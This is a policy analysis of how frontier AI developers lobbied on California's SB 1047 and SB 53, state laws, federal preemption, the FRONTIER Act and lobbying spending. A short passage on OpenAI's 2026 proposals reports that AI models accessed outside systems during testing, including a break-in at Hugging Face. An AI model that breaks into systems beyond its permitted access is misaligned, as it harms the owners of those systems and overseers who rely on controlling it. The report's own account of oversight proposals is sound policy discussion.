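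To justify that last part, Anthropic compared a model with a laptop. Courts do not blame the manufacturer when a terrorist uses a laptop to plan an attack, because the manufacturer has no realistic way to prevent it. But a developer can in principle train an AI model to refuse, so Anthropic, which the bill would have covered, conceded that developers had a duty to investigate catastrophic misuse and take reasonable steps against it.

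However, deterrence has weaknesses against catastrophic risk. A safety law most needs to reach the companies that don't believe in the danger, but Anthropic counted it as an advantage of deterrence that people who doubted the risk could choose not to guard against it, at their own peril. Damages deter a company only up to the amount it can pay, and a disaster with mass casualties could cost more than the developer is worth. A regulator who must wait for harm acts too late for the victims, as Elon Musk had complained to the governors in 2017.

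The appropriations committee amended the bill in mid-August. Anthropic described the new version as halfway between its own proposal and the original.

| Anthropic's request in July | The bill after the August amendments |
|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Abolished, but some of its powers moved to another state agency |
| Sharply limit enforcement before harm | Limited substantially, but the attorney general could still ask a court for an order before any harm |
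| Take the quality of a safety plan into account when deciding liability | Adopted |
| Cover modified versions of a model only if the modification cost at least $10 million or 10 percent of the original's cost, whichever was greater | Adopted in part, with a $10 million threshold |
| Drop the customer checks for computing clusters | Kept |
| Allow 15 days instead of 72 hours to report incidents | Not adopted |
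| Narrow the whistleblower protections | Not adopted |

Platformer's *California's controversial AI bill is on the verge of becoming law* quotes Wiener as saying he believed the amendments had "addressed the core concerns expressed by Anthropic and many others in the industry".

Dario Amodei then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom on August 21. Anthropic (2024) said it believed the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but was not certain. It warned that serious misuse of AI might be as little as one to three years away. It liked the requirement to publish safety plans because some companies still had none, and because nothing then stopped a company from misleading the public about its plan or test results. It still worried about vague rules for auditors and about court orders issued before any harm had occurred. The letter was favorable overall, but Amodei wrote it to inform Newsom's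 decision and did not ask him to sign the bill.

### What OpenAI, Google, Meta and Musk told California

OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener on the same day to oppose the bill. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, argued that national security and competition with China required federal rules for frontier models. He wanted "a federally-driven set of AI policies, rather than a patchwork of state laws". He wrote that the federal government had the experts on chemical, biological and nuclear threats, and that states would dilute that limited expertise if they competed for the same people. He also warned that the bill would slow innovation and lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California.

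Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was nearly right. Kwon mentioned the safety protocols and the state board that would oversee developers, but he objected to California running them, not to how they would work. He also endorsed the bill's aim of making sure that companies develop and deploy frontier models safely.

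OpenAI could fairly say it was consistent, since Altman had taken his licensing proposal to Congress and not to a state. But the federal measures Kwon cited were far weaker than Altman's proposal. He named three bills OpenAI had endorsed: by his own description, one gave congressional backing to the US AI Safety Institute, another widened access to research resources and the third paid for AI education. He also pointed to the voluntary commitments of 2023. Nothing he described would have made a developer pass a test before releasing a model. Amodei took the opposite view in his own letter that day, writing that federal action might be best in theory but that he worried Congress would not act in time. Two years later, Congress had still not passed a frontier safety law.

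Google and Meta also put their objections in writing. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) quotes Google's claim that SB 1047 would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment". A Reuters summary carried by ThePrint attributes a similar complaint to Meta, so one outlet may have confused the two letters. Meta wrote in June that the bill would deter innovation and discourage companies from releasing open models, which anyone can download and modify. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that Meta's California policy lead, Kevin McKinley, called SB 1047 "actually a really hard bill to red line and fix". A few weeks earlier, Anthropic had sent the legislature a seven-page letter proposing fixes.

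SB 1047 would have protected employees who reported dangerous models to the state, even if no one had broken the law. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had quit OpenAI and accused it of "recklessly racing", supported the bill partly because of these protections. The Markup found that Meta, Microsoft and Google said little about them in their long letters to lawmakers. Anthropic did address them, but it wanted them to cover only reports that a company had made false statements about its safety plan or failed to follow it, and to exclude contractors. It feared that broader protections would lead to leaks of trade secrets.

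Musk was the clearest supporter of the bill among the developers' leaders. His company xAI would have had to obey the law once it trained a large enough model. On August 26 he posted that it was "a tough call", but that California should probably pass the bill, according to Fortune (2024). He said he had advocated AI regulation for more than 20 years, and his position matched what he had told the governors in 2017.

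### The objections on their merits

Developers and their allies mainly objected that SB 1047 would harm open models, that only the federal government should regulate such risks, and that the bill created liability before anyone had agreed on standards. Each objection had some merit, though the bill's sponsors had answers.

#### Harm to open models

Developers cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it. Meta feared being held responsible for what others did with its models, and complained of "disproportionate obligations on model developers", as GovTech reported. Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024), three organizations that support open development, shared the goals of SB 1047 but asked Wiener for changes to protect the open-source community. Before the veto, Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the AI company Databricks, predicted that if the bill passed,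 foreign open models, probably Chinese ones, would overtake American ones within a year.

The sponsors pointed out that the shutdown duty covered only models under a developer's control, so downloaded models would not contain a kill switch. The $100 million threshold would also exempt nearly all startups, and the August amendments exempted people who spent less than $10 million modifying someone else's model.

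These replies addressed the startups' objections better than Meta's. The June text required a developer to take reasonable safeguards against critical harm from both its original model and modified copies, and it recognized that a modification could remove the safeguards. If the modifier was not responsible for cheap modifications, the original developer was likely to remain responsible for them. Although the bill required only reasonable safeguards, nobody could be sure what a court would consider reasonable for a model the developer no longer controlled.

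#### Rules better made in Washington

Some Democrats in Congress also wanted federal rules. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Wiener on August 7 that she rarely contacted the state legislature about its bills but felt obliged to (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). OpenAI quoted her warning that companies might incorporate elsewhere or not release their models in California. Eight of the state's Democratic members of Congress asked Newsom for a veto on August 15. After the amendments, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) told the Assembly's speaker that the bill had improved but still had "substantial problems".

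Wiener told startup founders that he had no confidence Washington would act. He also recalled that many technology companies had threatened to leave California when it passed its privacy law in 2018, and then stayed. That precedent weakens the warning about an exodus, but it does little to answer Kwon's point about expertise, because judging how useful a model would be for a biological attack requires knowledge that a privacy regulator doesn't need. Anthropic suggested that California get around this problem by using guidance the federal AI Safety Institute was expected to publish.

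#### Liability before standards

Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, accused Wiener of "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. In September the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) and other business groups asked for a veto, citing, among other things, "untenable liability risks regardless of culpability". About 130 startup founders signed a letter claiming that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse. Wiener disputed this. The bill would have made it perjury to lie to the state about a model's design or tests, but would not have made honest mistakes a crime.

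The sponsors thought the industry was asking for special treatment. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund said that a company that imposed such a severe risk on the public without good reason "should be prepared to take responsibility for the consequences". Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, a youth group that co-sponsored the bill, said it would hold AI companies to the same standards as makers of almost any other product. Committee staff said the required risk assessments broadly matched what developers already claimed to do.

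Sherman was right that testing for catastrophic risk had no settled standards in 2024. Anthropic agreed but drew a different conclusion. It thought the threat of liability would push companies to develop good practices, which courts could then use to judge them. The first court to hear such a case would still have little guidance, but if liability has to wait for standards, companies have less reason to help write them.

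NetChoice (2024), a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, argued more broadly that the harms in SB 1047 were "entirely theoretical", since nobody had yet misused such a model to cause mass casualties. That was true, but a law against catastrophes is useful only if it is in place before the first one. The argument is also hard to reconcile with the extinction statement, which the head of Google DeepMind had signed a year earlier. A trade group doesn't necessarily speak for every member, but Google also opposed the bill in its own name.

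### The veto

The Senate passed SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1 in May. Fortune (2024) reported that the Assembly approved it on August 28, after former House speaker Nancy Pelosi, Representative Ro Khanna and San Francisco mayor London Breed had come out against it. Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29.

In his message to the Senate, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to how the bill chose which models to regulate. He argued that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill would apply strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, whether or not anyone had deployed it in a high-risk setting. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft had made a similar case in Brussels for regulating uses.

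But Newsom rejected two of the industry's main arguments: that there was no problem to solve, and that California had no role in matters of national security. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing, provided the state based it on evidence. The veto was a victory for OpenAI, although Newsom did not accept OpenAI's reason for it.

His objection to regulating by size is harder to assess because a year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. He may have found a crude threshold more acceptable in a law that mostly requires disclosure, since mistakes would burden companies less. Extending SB 1047 to smaller models, as his criticism seemed to suggest, would also have covered many of the startups that the bill's opponents said they were defending.

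### SB 53 and the laws that followed

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report became the basis for Wiener's next bill, SB 53. The Senate passed it 37 to 0. According to California State Assembly staff, the July version required a safety framework and a public report on each new model, but set no standard for the precautions themselves. A committee amendment would require developers to disclose whether they could shut down their models, but would not require them to have that ability.

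SB 53 included much of what Anthropic had asked for in July 2024. The company decides what goes into its plan, and the state can penalize it for misleading the public. The July 2025 version of the bill also gave developers 15 days to report an incident, which SB 1047 had not. But SB 53 left out the other half of the bargain Anthropic had proposed, making developers share liability when a bad plan contributes to a catastrophe.

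Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI had written to Newsom in August, asking California to treat developers as compliant if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The trade groups remained hostile. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill in July, and the California Chamber of Commerce led a coalition that opposed the bill unless lawmakers amended it. Lawmakers later dropped the bill's requirement for yearly outside audits starting in 2030.

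New York's RAISE Act changed in a similar way. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred a developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much as SB 1047 would have. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after legislators agreed to amendments that dropped the ban and brought the act close to SB 53. But in 2026 the Illinois legislature passed SB 315, which included the kind of yearly outside audit that California had dropped.

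### Do the companies prefer disclosure to liability?

| Law or bill | Company | Position | Main request or argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2022) | OpenAI | Sought amendments | Do not treat general-purpose models as high risk |
| EU AI Act (by 2023) | Google, Microsoft | Sought amendments | Put the strictest duties on companies that apply a model to risky uses |
| SB 1047 (2024) | OpenAI | Opposed | Frontier models are a federal matter |
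| SB 1047 (2024) | Anthropic | Sought amendments, then cautiously favorable | Share liability after a catastrophe; limit enforcement before one |
| SB 1047 (2024) | Google | Opposed | California would become a bad place to develop AI |
| SB 1047 (2024) | Meta | Opposed | Developers would answer for other people's use of open models |
| SB 1047 (2024) | Musk, for himself | Supported | AI is a risk to the public |
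| SB 53 (2025) | Anthropic | Supported | Developers should disclose how they manage catastrophic risk |
| SB 53 (2025) | OpenAI | Sought another route to compliance | Let federal or EU commitments count |

There is some evidence that developers accept disclosure more readily than liability. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 but had never quite endorsed SB 1047. The California Chamber of Commerce asked for a veto of SB 1047 but was open to a suitably amended SB 53. In Brussels, OpenAI preferred a duty to label AI-generated content to the heavier duties that came with high-risk status.

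But liability can't fully explain why SB 53 met softer opposition than SB 1047. Anthropic volunteered to accept liability in 2024, on terms it had helped to write, and OpenAI's letter against SB 1047 did not mention it. SB 53 also dropped the earlier bill's new regulator, shutdown duty and ban on releasing a dangerous model, and any of these changes could have softened the opposition.

A simpler explanation is that companies most readily accepted rules that resembled what they already did. By May 2024 sixteen companies had promised to publish safety frameworks, so a law requiring one mainly added work for companies that hadn't published one. The provisions companies resisted hardest would have let a state agency, an auditor or a court decide whether their precautions were good enough.

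## Why do the developers want one federal law?

Developers want one federal law mainly because they sell the same model in every state and would rather follow one set of rules than fifty. In 2025 OpenAI asked the federal government to override state laws and offered voluntary cooperation in return. By September 2026 it was asking Congress for mandatory rules and supporting state laws until Congress acted. Anthropic opposed a proposal to ban state AI laws without setting a federal standard.

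### The patchwork argument and the reply

A company can't easily train one model for California and another for Texas. If two states define a safety incident differently, the company has to track and report incidents twice. If one state is much stricter than the rest, its rule becomes the national rule in practice, even though people in other states had no vote on it. Supporters of a federal law also worry about losing ground to China. MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* quotes Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, warning against "a patchwork of fifty different state laws."

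The trade group CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, according to Broadband Breakfast. CCIA also estimates that preemption would save the federal government roughly $600 billion, but about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. The estimate is therefore mostly a forecast of economic growth and gives little indication of what companies spend on complying with state laws.

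The argument is also weaker for catastrophic risk than for AI law in general, because most state AI laws deal with other matters and the frontier safety measures in California, New York and Illinois are similar. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) describes these measures as the start of a harmonized approach. State measures could still diverge. Illinois added a yearly outside audit, and a Utah bill that failed in 2026 would have required child protection plans for some chatbots and let whistleblowers sue.

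Opponents reply that Congress has passed no frontier safety law, so overriding the states would remove the only American rules written for catastrophic AI risk. Developers would still be subject to general law, such as negligence law, but would no longer have to publish a safety framework. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said in a statement quoted by MeriTalk that state lawmakers had been "a backstop for tech accountability" while Congress stalled. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), a watchdog group, warned that preemption could also threaten laws on other subjects, such as a Massachusetts law against deepfake pornography.

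A federal standard would resolve the first objection if it took effect before the state rules lapsed. It would not settle whether states should be free to go further, and Congress may be slow to update the law as the technology changes.

### March 2025: requests to the White House

In early 2025 the White House invited comments on its upcoming AI Action Plan. In its March submission, OpenAI proposed that the federal government shield developers from state rules on frontier model security. In return, developers would cooperate voluntarily with a federal body that could test their models for national security risks. Google also asked for federal legislation to override state laws on frontier models, and complained that some export controls overburdened American cloud companies.

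Anthropic did not make preemption one of its main requests. It wanted the government to build up its own ability to test models for biological and cyber risks, tighten controls on chip exports and help secure AI laboratories against theft. Meta focused on defending open models, which it said would keep the world building on American rather than Chinese technology.

All four companies appealed to national security. OpenAI and Google used it to argue for fewer state rules, while Anthropic used it to argue for more government testing. OpenAI's offer differed greatly from Sam Altman's 2023 testimony, when he told the Senate that powerful models should have to pass safety tests before release.

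### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a moratorium that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws aimed at AI for ten years. The bill included no federal safety standard to replace those laws, which was the outcome opponents of preemption feared most.

Dario Amodei argued against the ten-year moratorium in a *New York Times* essay that June, calling it too blunt and far too long when AI was changing so quickly. He wanted Congress to make frontier developers disclose how they test for serious risks and what they do about them. He accepted that a national transparency standard, once it existed, could replace state laws. Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) gives "too blunt" as his view of federal preemption in general, but in 2025 he was describing the moratorium.

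The Senate tried to save the moratorium by tying it to federal broadband money. Negotiations over a shorter version collapsed, and on July 1 senators voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The margin overstates the opposition, because some senators who had backed the moratorium voted to drop it once they had clearly lost. A later attempt to pass it through the annual defense bill also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

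### The executive order of December 2025

President Trump then tried to restrain the states without Congress. Executive Order 14365, signed on December 11, 2025, told the attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some funding from a federal broadband program.

An executive order directs federal officials and cannot repeal a state law, so the task force has to persuade a judge that a law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal statute. For example, the Federal Trade Commission's proposed policy statement of July 2026 treats a law like Colorado's AI Act as "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme", as quoted by Broadband Breakfast. Under implied preemption, a state law that conflicts with federal law gives way even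 if Congress never wrote a clause overriding it. This argument is hard to make about catastrophic risk because there is no federal frontier safety law for a state law to conflict with.

The campaign may have changed what states did. xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's AI Act. Colorado replaced the act in May 2026, before any court had ruled, with a version that the civil liberties group EPIC said removes "many important safety and testing requirements".

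Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the White House wrote to Utah's Senate majority leader in February 2026 that it was "categorically opposed" to Doug Fiefia's frontier safety bill. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but then died in the Senate. Neither case proves that federal pressure was decisive, but a state legislature has good reason to avoid an expensive lawsuit or a quarrel with the president.

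### OpenAI's call for mandatory rules

On September 9, 2026, OpenAI asked for binding federal regulation. Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) that the prospect of AI speeding up its own development "demands more than voluntary commitments". Reuters noted in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) that the call followed several incidents in which AI models had accessed outside systems during testing.

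Lehane wanted Congress to act before it adjourned, and proposed a law that would cover only the few well-funded laboratories developing the most capable systems. It would include:

- common tests and independent assessments of frontier models;
- stronger cybersecurity and national preparedness;
- clear rules for reporting serious incidents;
- shared measures of progress toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build successive generations of more capable AI.

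He also wanted to require developers to monitor their models for misaligned behavior, meaning actions that go against what people intended. If a model broke through another organization's security during testing and accessed or damaged protected systems, the developer would have to notify that organization promptly in writing. This duty would apply to a break-in like the one at Hugging Face that July.

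Lehane's most far-reaching request was that governments set "shared safety bars for when and how development should slow or stop". He did not propose a license or explain who would enforce those bars and what would happen to a company that missed them. The post did not mention liability for harm, which Anthropic had offered to accept on limited terms in 2024.

OpenAI had changed its position on the states as well. In 2024 it opposed SB 1047, arguing that frontier safety was a federal matter. Lehane now wrote that states should "fill the vacuum" until Congress acted, and endorsed four more California bills. One would create a process for designating independent organizations to assess AI risks, another would regulate AI auditors, and a third would protect young people who use companion chatbots. The fourth would require companies that make synthetic DNA, or the machines that produce it, to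 follow federal screening standards. He acknowledged that OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of the four and had reconsidered because of a recent jump in AI capabilities.

He also listed SB 53 among the laws OpenAI had supported. That overstates the company's support, since in August 2025 it asked Governor Newsom to let developers meet California's requirements through federal or European commitments.

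OpenAI calls its strategy "reverse federalism", in which states converge on similar safeguards and Congress later writes them into national law. This is a real change from asking for relief in exchange for voluntary cooperation. Lehane wrote that harmonizing the rules "does not mean freezing requirements in place", but he did not say whether a state could still impose stricter rules after Congress had acted, which is the central question about preemption.

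### The FRONTIER Act as introduced

The main House bill on frontier safety began as part of a 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the draft on June 4, 2026. It would have overridden state laws on the development of AI models for three years but let states regulate how people use them. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that two technology trade groups supported the draft, while the Democratic co-chairs of a House AI commission said it "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states wrote to oppose overriding state laws.

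The sponsors narrowed the preemption clause and introduced the frontier safety provisions separately on July 23. Capitol Releases reports that the changes won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft. As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides developers into three tiers, each with all the duties of the tier below it.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
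|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development in three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year |
| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on AI development in three years | Submit to continuing assessment by a licensed verification organization |

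The yearly audit checks whether a company follows its own framework. In the top-tier assessment, the verifier must judge whether the company's precautions are good enough. In California, companies had resisted this kind of outside judgment the most. A new under secretary of commerce would license the verifiers, who would have to be independent of the AI industry.

Verifiers would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. The bill would therefore permit a greater risk of disaster if a model were useful enough. Verifiers would have to weigh, say, faster medical research against a small chance of mass death, and there is no accepted way to do that. They would also be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless willful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Immunity might draw more firms into a new and risky business,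 but it would also weaken their incentive to be careful.

The bill would give the secretary of commerce power to suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only by making a new finding of danger. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and a willful violation could bring up to ten years in prison. In June, Amodei had called for a similar power to block dangerous models. But the bill would also make these orders the only way any federal official, including the president, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

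The law could become weaker over time because the bill lets the under secretary raise the thresholds for computing power and money but not lower them. If developers found ways to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them.

### What would happen to a state audit law?

Whether a state can keep its own audit rule depends on whether the federal law lets states go beyond its requirements. The bill as introduced would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside auditing or incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of laws this clause targets. States could still protect minors, regulate the people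 and businesses that use AI, and enforce general laws that do not single out AI developers. Their attorneys general could also help enforce the federal act.

Suppose a state requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every six months. The federal bill requires an audit only once a year. A federal ceiling would prevent the state from enforcing its rule, so developers would need one audit a year. If the federal law were a floor, the state's rule would still apply, and a developer operating there would need two.

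The difference matters more for a company that the federal audit does not cover. Suppose a developer has trained a model above the 10²⁶ threshold, had $600 million in revenue last year and spent $800 million on AI development over three years. It would not need a federal audit, because its spending is below the bill's $1 billion test. A state could cover it by requiring audits of every frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue, the threshold California uses for large developers.

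| State audit rule | Under a ceiling | Under a floor |
|---|---|---|
| An audit every two years | The yearly federal audit replaces it | The yearly federal audit replaces it |
| An audit every six months | Developers have one federal audit a year | Developers have two audits a year |
| A yearly audit that also covers the $600 million company | That company has no required audit | That company still has a yearly audit |

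A federal floor would still leave some disputes. A state might require more frequent audits but let the auditor examine fewer documents, and someone would have to decide whether its law was more protective overall. Developers would also still face some of the patchwork of state laws they complain about, although every state would start from the same minimum.

The bill's preemption clause also has no delayed start date, while a large developer would have up to a year after enactment to arrange its first federal audit. A state audit requirement could therefore become unenforceable months before a federal audit began. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, praised the bill but asked the sponsors to keep state laws in force until the federal replacements were ready, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *What They're Saying*.

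It is also unclear whether the clause covers existing state laws. "New" could mean duties that a state creates after the act passes, or any duty beyond what federal law requires. Trahan's summary lists existing state laws as targets, which suggests the second reading, but a court would not have to adopt that reading.

### Trahan's revision and the developers' positions

On November 19 Trahan released an outline that would make the federal rules a minimum that states could exceed, rather than a maximum, though she had not published the full text by the end of the month. According to Lau and colleagues, Politico reported that her new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him.

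Trahan's office quoted nine groups praising the original bill in July, but none was a frontier developer. OpenAI came close to endorsing it in September, when Lehane wrote that the company expected to support legislation that "materially raises the safety bar". But he didn't name a federal bill, and several were under discussion. The audits of recursive self-improvement in Trahan's bill would fit OpenAI's proposals well. Her federal minimum standard might suit the company less, because developers would still have to follow any stricter state rules.

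Anthropic's position on preemption is clearer than its position on the bill. Reuters reports that Public First Action, a political group Anthropic helps fund, opposes federal preemption of state AI laws. A federal law that set only minimum standards would protect stricter state laws, but Anthropic might still object to some of the bill's audit or reporting rules. Google asked for federal preemption in 2025, and xAI sued to stop Colorado's law, but neither action shows that the company would support a bill that also lets the government suspend a model.

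Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, was more hopeful. He said that both the large developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure and outside audits (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). If he is right, the hardest part of the negotiation is deciding what happens to state laws.

### The November 2026 elections

Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November and a vote by the full House in December. But the Democrats won control of both chambers on November 3, and by the end of the month the bill's two sponsors disagreed about its preemption clause. Unless Congress passes the bill by early January, Trahan will have to introduce it again.

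The new House majority makes a ceiling, a federal law that states can't exceed, less likely and a floor, which states can add to, more likely. A floor would be harder to pass in the Senate, where it would still need some Republican votes, and President Trump could veto it. The White House has asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard", which is difficult to reconcile with a floor. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) identifies openings for bipartisan bills but describes their scope and timing as uncertain under divided government.

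Public concern may push the parties toward a deal. In one exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But the question combined the two issues, and voters also passed more than 40 local or state measures to restrict data centers, so some may have cared more about electricity bills or construction near their homes than about catastrophic risk. In November, House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write bills and to brief Congress when AI systems malfunction.

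The elections also made waiting riskier for developers. Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of government in six more states. If Congress does nothing, those states can write their own frontier AI laws, with audits or liability rules that the companies like less than California's. Developers that want Congress to limit what states can require may have to accept stronger federal duties in return, and Democrats who are content with the state laws have little reason to settle for weak ones.

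## Do money and self-interest explain what the companies say?

Self-interest explains much of how the developers lobby, but not everything they say about catastrophe. Meta spends the most on lobbying and has been among the companies least willing to accept safety rules. Anthropic has increased its lobbying spending much faster than OpenAI, but it has also asked for rules that would cost it money. The suspicion that companies issue warnings to hold back competitors is most plausible when a proposed rule would hurt a rival more than the company proposing it.

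### What the developers spend on lobbying

Anthropic first registered to lobby in 2023, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023), and OpenAI hired its first in-house lobbyist that year. The two companies' lobbying spending has since risen steeply but is still well below Meta's. The table shows spending on federal lobbying on all subjects, in millions of dollars. A dash means the tallies used here give no figure for that company.

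| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | over 10 | — | 26.29 | 7.1 | 5.99 | 5.9 |
| Google (Alphabet) | over 10 | — | 13.10 | 2.9 | 3.57 | — |
| Microsoft | over 10 | — | 9.36 | at least 2 | 2.69 | at least 2 |
| Anthropic | 0.21 | 0.72 | over 3 | 1.56 | 1.97 | 2.11 |
| OpenAI | 0.26 | 1.76 | over 2.1 | 1.02 | 1.20 | 1.53 |

Henshall (2024) reported that Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft each spent over $10 million on lobbying in 2023. *AI Lobby Expands* gives OpenAI's figure for that year, citing the research group OpenSecrets, and Anthropic's comes from the Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*. The 2024 column is the least reliable because it depends on PowerMap (2026), a website that seems to have labeled some larger companies' 2025 totals as 2024. Its OpenAI figure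 is plausible, though, because the company had already spent $800,000 by mid-2024.

*Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* gives Bloomberg's 2025 totals for the three largest companies. The OpenAI figure covers only the first nine months, and the Anthropic figure is a minimum calculated from its quarterly spending. The 2026 figures come mainly from press reports of the companies' filings, including Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) and *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), and, for Meta's third quarter, Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* (2026) gives minimum figures for Microsoft and reports that Google regularly spends more than $3 million a quarter.

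Each filing gives one total for all the subjects a company lobbied on, so outsiders can't tell how much it spent on catastrophic risk. In the second quarter of 2026, Meta's lobbyists worked on online child safety, privacy and energy as well as AI transparency. In the third quarter, Anthropic listed chip export controls, AI provisions in a child safety bill and a bill about who pays for data centers' electricity. OpenAI listed copyright, cybersecurity assessments of frontier models and oversight of AI safety, and reported contacts with Congress, the White House and three federal agencies.

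Lobbying on a topic can also fit opposite motives. OpenAI lobbied on antitrust protection for competitors that share information. Companies may need that protection to warn each other about dangerous models, because the law restricts cooperation between rivals, but they could also use it to divide a market. Lobbying filings don't show which terms a company wanted or whether it got them, as Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out.

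Rising lobbying totals don't establish a motive either. Food & Water Watch's *AI Giants Anthropic and Open AI Supercharged Lobbying Spending Under Trump* (2026) found that Anthropic spent 494 percent more on lobbying, and OpenAI 98.5 percent more, in the first five quarters after President Trump took office than in the five before. But for part of that period Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon over how the military could use its models, which gave it a reason to hire lobbyists whatever it thought about safety.

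Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, says the lobbying has been "as much about deterring regulation" as about winning government support for the industry, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC*. The sums spent on lobbying are small for companies of this size, so even a slight chance of changing an expensive rule could justify them.

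The companies also use their money to hire lobbyists. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) counted 307 lobbyists working in early 2026 for Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, or more than one for every two members of Congress. Alphabet had 88 and Meta 86. Most of the lobbyists had other subjects to cover, but a company with 80 lobbyists can follow an obscure amendment that a small nonprofit would miss.

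### Why one quarter has two totals

Published totals can differ even when they draw on the same filings. Infobae, a news site, reports that the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, put combined lobbying by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026. The companies' own filings give a smaller sum:

$2.15 million (Nvidia) + $2.11 million (Anthropic) + $1.53 million (OpenAI) = $5.79 million

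The accounting difference that Infobae cites can't explain the $1.7 million gap, because each company reported one figure and the three figures add up to $5.79 million whichever definition of lobbying each company used. Nvidia used the tax code's definition, while the other two used the one in the lobbying law. The two definitions cover somewhat different activities, which is a good reason not to compare Nvidia's figure too closely with OpenAI's.

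Double counting is a more likely explanation. When a company hires an outside lobbying firm, the firm files its own report listing the fee as income. The company's report should already include that fee as an expense, so adding the two reports counts the fee twice.

The previous quarter, the second, fits this explanation. POGO said its total had since risen 23 percent, which implies a second-quarter total of about $6.1 million. The three companies reported $4.42 million for that quarter, based on figures in *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026). The gap was therefore about $1.7 million in both quarters, as expected if the companies paid outside firms steady fees and POGO counted those fees twice.

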